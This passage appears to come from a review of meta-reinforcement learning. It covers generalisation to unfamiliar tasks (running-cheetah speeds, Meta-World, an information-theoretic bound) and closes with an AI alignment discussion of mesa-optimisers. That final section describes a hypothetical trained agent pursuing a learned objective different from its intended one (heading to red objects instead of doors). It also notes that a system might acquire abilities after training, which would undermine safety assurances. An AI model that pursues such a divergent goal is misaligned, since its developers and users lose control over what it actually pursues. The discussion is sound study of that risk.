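Melo (2022), in *Transformers are Meta-Reinforcement Learners*, tested this with the running cheetah. Target speeds were drawn uniformly between 0 and 3 during training, and the test used 20 targets between 3 and 4, outside that range. Melo compared five methods: RL², MAML, PEARL, VariBAD and a transformer trained in much the same way as RL². Each method was trained from three random starting points.

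PEARL and VariBAD are informative because their designers built them to recognize a familiar kind of task. Both learn to describe the current task by a short list of numbers, which the policy receives as input. PEARL explores by drawing a guess about the task and acting on it, as Thompson sampling does. VariBAD trains a recurrent network to turn the history into a probability distribution over task descriptions. A second network must be able to predict rewards and transitions from that distribution.

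The transformer did best by a clear margin. PEARL had been the strongest method on the original running tasks but did poorly on the new speeds, and VariBAD's results were unstable across episodes. Melo concludes that these two had no useful description of tasks outside the training range, and that all the methods except the transformer had memorised aspects of the training distribution.

Hoppmann and Scholz say that RL² did much better than MAML in this test and call its performance surprisingly good. They suspect that it did well because it adapts quickly, but say that this cannot be determined from the published figures. Melo reports the scores only as curves, and Hoppmann and Scholz read them differently in two passages. One passage gives about −500 for MAML and about −100 for the methods with memory, while the other gives no better than −400 for MAML and about −150 for RL². The ranking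 is therefore more reliable than the size of the gaps.

A rough calculation can help readers interpret these scores. It assumes that episodes last 200 steps, as in Mishra and colleagues' version, and that the reward depends only on the difference between actual and target speed. With an average target of 3.5, an agent that always ran at the same speed would score as follows.

| Constant speed | Average score per episode |
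|---|---|
| 0 | −700 |
| 1.5, the middle of the training range | −400 |
| 3, the fastest target in training | −100 |

By this estimate, MAML did no better than an agent running at a medium training speed. The transformer, whose score Hoppmann and Scholz give as about −100, did roughly as well as an agent that always ran at the fastest training speed. An agent could reach that score by treating every new target as the nearest familiar one, so even the best result does not require learning an unfamiliar task.

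The test also requires the network to identify the new target speed and to run at it. Identifying the target is no harder than before, because the reward of −3.5 that the robot receives at rest is enough to work it out. But running at 3.5 requires movements that outer training never rewarded. A network with a perfectly general way of identifying targets could still fail because it never learned those movements.

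MAML may have been at a particular disadvantage. In Melo's standard adaptation test, each agent had six episodes per task, fewer than the 20 that MAML used for one gradient step in Mishra and colleagues' comparison. If the test with faster targets was equally short, it measured only quick adaptation. With enough data, gradient steps could in principle teach the robot to run faster, whereas RL² can adapt only by changing its hidden state.

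### A mixed record on robot benchmarks

Hoppmann and Scholz's review is much less favourable about RL² on familiar kinds of tasks. They report very poor final performance in several studies of simulated running and on Meta-World, a benchmark in which a robot arm reaches, pushes and otherwise handles objects. They say RL² improves slightly at first and then hardly at all. They suggest that a single recurrent network has trouble covering the best strategies for all the tasks in a distribution.

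The original studies' results are less uniform. On the most complex Meta-World set that Melo used, RL² trailed the transformer but ended ahead of VariBAD. Melo suspects that learning to predict rewards and transitions across such different tasks gave VariBAD's recurrent network conflicting signals. In *Hierarchical Transformers are Efficient Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (2024), two transformers succeeded in more than 80 per cent of test runs on reaching tasks, while RL² had more variable results and difficulty generalising reliably.

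The review also seems inconsistent. In the section on MAML, Hoppmann and Scholz count RL² among the methods that score around −25 on the running-speed task from the first episode, compared with −150 for MAML. Two pages later, they cite the same figures from Melo's study as evidence that RL² performs poorly.

Low scores on tasks from the training distribution are weak evidence for either reading. A network that does badly on these tasks has learned neither a good general algorithm nor good recognition, so the problem is more likely to be the outer training. Hoppmann and Scholz note that recurrent agents are very sensitive to their starting weights and to the choice of outer algorithm. They also cite a finding that RL² works better with the newer proximal policy optimisation than with TRPO, which Duan and colleagues used in 2016.

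Studies also define unfamiliar tasks differently. *Hierarchical Transformers are Efficient Meta-Reinforcement Learners* uses "out of distribution" for any set of tasks that does not overlap with the training tasks. That definition would include the new mazes in Duan and colleagues' main test, although they were randomly generated in the same way as the training mazes. Success on such tasks shows that a network has not merely memorised individual examples, but it is much weaker evidence that the network can handle tasks of a different kind.

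### Why a change of distribution is hard

Beck and colleagues trace the difficulty to the training objective, which averages performance over sampled training tasks. Test tasks may differ from those sampled, and the problem gets worse when some of them lie outside the training distribution.

They illustrate fast adaptation with an agent whose goal is always somewhere on a circle around its starting point. A well-trained agent could walk to the circle and follow it until it finds the goal. If the goal were twice as far away, the agent could follow the old circle for the whole trial without finding it, even though this search was excellent on its training tasks.

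Beck and colleagues treat work on learning general-purpose algorithms, which do not depend on a narrow task distribution, as a separate branch of the field. The 2016 experiments belong to the branch that aims at fast adaptation within a given distribution. Beck and colleagues list extending those methods to broader distributions as an open problem.

A recent theoretical result expresses the dependence on the task distribution in a formula. Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, gives an upper limit on how much discounted reward a learner can lose on average when it moves from its $n$ training tasks to a new distribution. With rewards between 0 and 1 and discount factor $\gamma$, the limit has the form

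$$J_{\text{train}}-J_{\text{test}}\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\sqrt{2D}+\sqrt{\frac{2I}{n}}+\sqrt{2\bar I}\right).$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the training distribution differs from the test distribution. $I$ measures how much the result of outer training depends on the particular training tasks, and $\bar I$ measures how much, on average, the adapted policies depend on the task they adapt to. More training tasks can reduce the second term but do not change the first.

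The limit quickly becomes too loose to be useful. Suppose there are only two tasks, equally common in training, and one makes up 90 per cent of the test. $D$ is then 0.51. With $\gamma=0.99$, the first term alone is 101, but no policy can earn more than 100 in discounted reward, so the limit excludes no possible result. For target speeds of 0 to 3 in training and 3 to 4 in testing, $D$ is infinite.

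A large $D$ does not mean that a network will fail, either. Wang and colleagues' networks, trained on two linked bandits, could handle a continuous range of them in testing, where the same counting rule is optimal. Transfer depends on whether the learned procedure still suits the new tasks, which a measure of distance between distributions may not capture.

Adding more kinds of training tasks does not always help. Liu analyses learners that train on a broad distribution of tasks but are tested on only a narrow part of it. Adding tasks only weakly related to the test tasks then brings little benefit and can even loosen the guarantee on the learner's performance. More training tasks help when the number of closely related ones also grows.

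### Did a learning algorithm emerge by itself?

The 2016 results also became part of a debate in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examined what could go wrong if training produced a network that is itself an optimiser. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible actions, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A trained network that does this is called a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below".

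The danger is that such a network's objective may differ from the one used in training. In the paper's example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. If the doors in a new maze are blue, the agent may still navigate skilfully but head for other red objects instead of the doors.

Hubinger and colleagues considered meta-learning research like the two 2016 papers the closest that existing machine learning had come to producing mesa-optimisers. They attributed the claim that each network ran a learning procedure to the group that made it. Under their definition, an optimiser must search for ways to achieve its objective, so a network's behaviour alone cannot show that it is one. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle without any such search.

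A network can learn within a trial without search in this sense. A network that keeps only the running count for the linked bandits learns which arm is better without comparing plans or scoring them against an objective.

In 2020 the question came up again on LessWrong, an online forum where AI safety is often discussed. Adam Scholl's post *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* summarised an interview with Botvinick, one of the DeepMind researchers behind the 2016 and 2018 papers. Botvinick described a second learning algorithm that emerged as if "out of thin air". By this account, such an algorithm emerges whenever reinforcement learning trains the weights of a system with memory on a series of related tasks. Scholl called the result a relatively clear example of mesa-optimisation, and tentative evidence that training tends strongly towards it.

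Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the result followed from basic reinforcement learning theory. If an agent doesn't know which arm is best, the best policy has to depend on past results, so successful training will produce a policy that does. Hubinger agreed that the post contained nothing new, and added that it offered no evidence about the network's internal structure and therefore none about mesa-optimisation. Scholl later noted in the post that both disagreed.

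Shah objected to treating the result as a surprise, not to the word "learning", and accepted that the network could be described either as responding to its observations or as running a separate learning algorithm. Both groups gave their networks a memory and the last reward as an input, and outer training favoured whatever use of them raised the total reward over a trial. One of Duan's control runs supports Shah's point. The single-episode network also had a memory, but training did not reward it for using what it stored, and it played bandits at random.

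Training selects for the behaviour, but this does not show how the network produces it. One commenter on the LessWrong post suggested a simple rule, such as usually picking the image that had recently earned the most. Another replied that researchers in this field think these networks do more than that and keep a summary of past results, like the one a Bayes-optimal player would keep. Mikulik, a co-author of Hubinger and colleagues' paper, later led the study that found such summaries in the hidden states of bandit networks. But neither a simple rule nor a summary of the evidence is a search, and the study did not look for search in the networks.

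Scholl found it hard to imagine how Duan and colleagues' maze agent could find the goal quickly without something one could reasonably call search. The agent does search the maze, but Hubinger and colleagues' definition concerns search among possible plans inside the network. A learned habit of entering unexplored corridors could find the goal without comparing routes in advance.

Another participant pointed out that the difference between learning a task and recognizing it among familiar ones matters for safety. If developers consider a system safe because it lacks some ability, that assurance could fail if the system can learn the ability after training. This concern applies whether or not the network searches, and it grows with how far the learning extends beyond the training distribution.

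The two-step task came closest of the 2016 experiments to testing for internal search, because a planner has to compare where its possible actions lead. But the network could have made its planner-like choices from stored habits, without any search.
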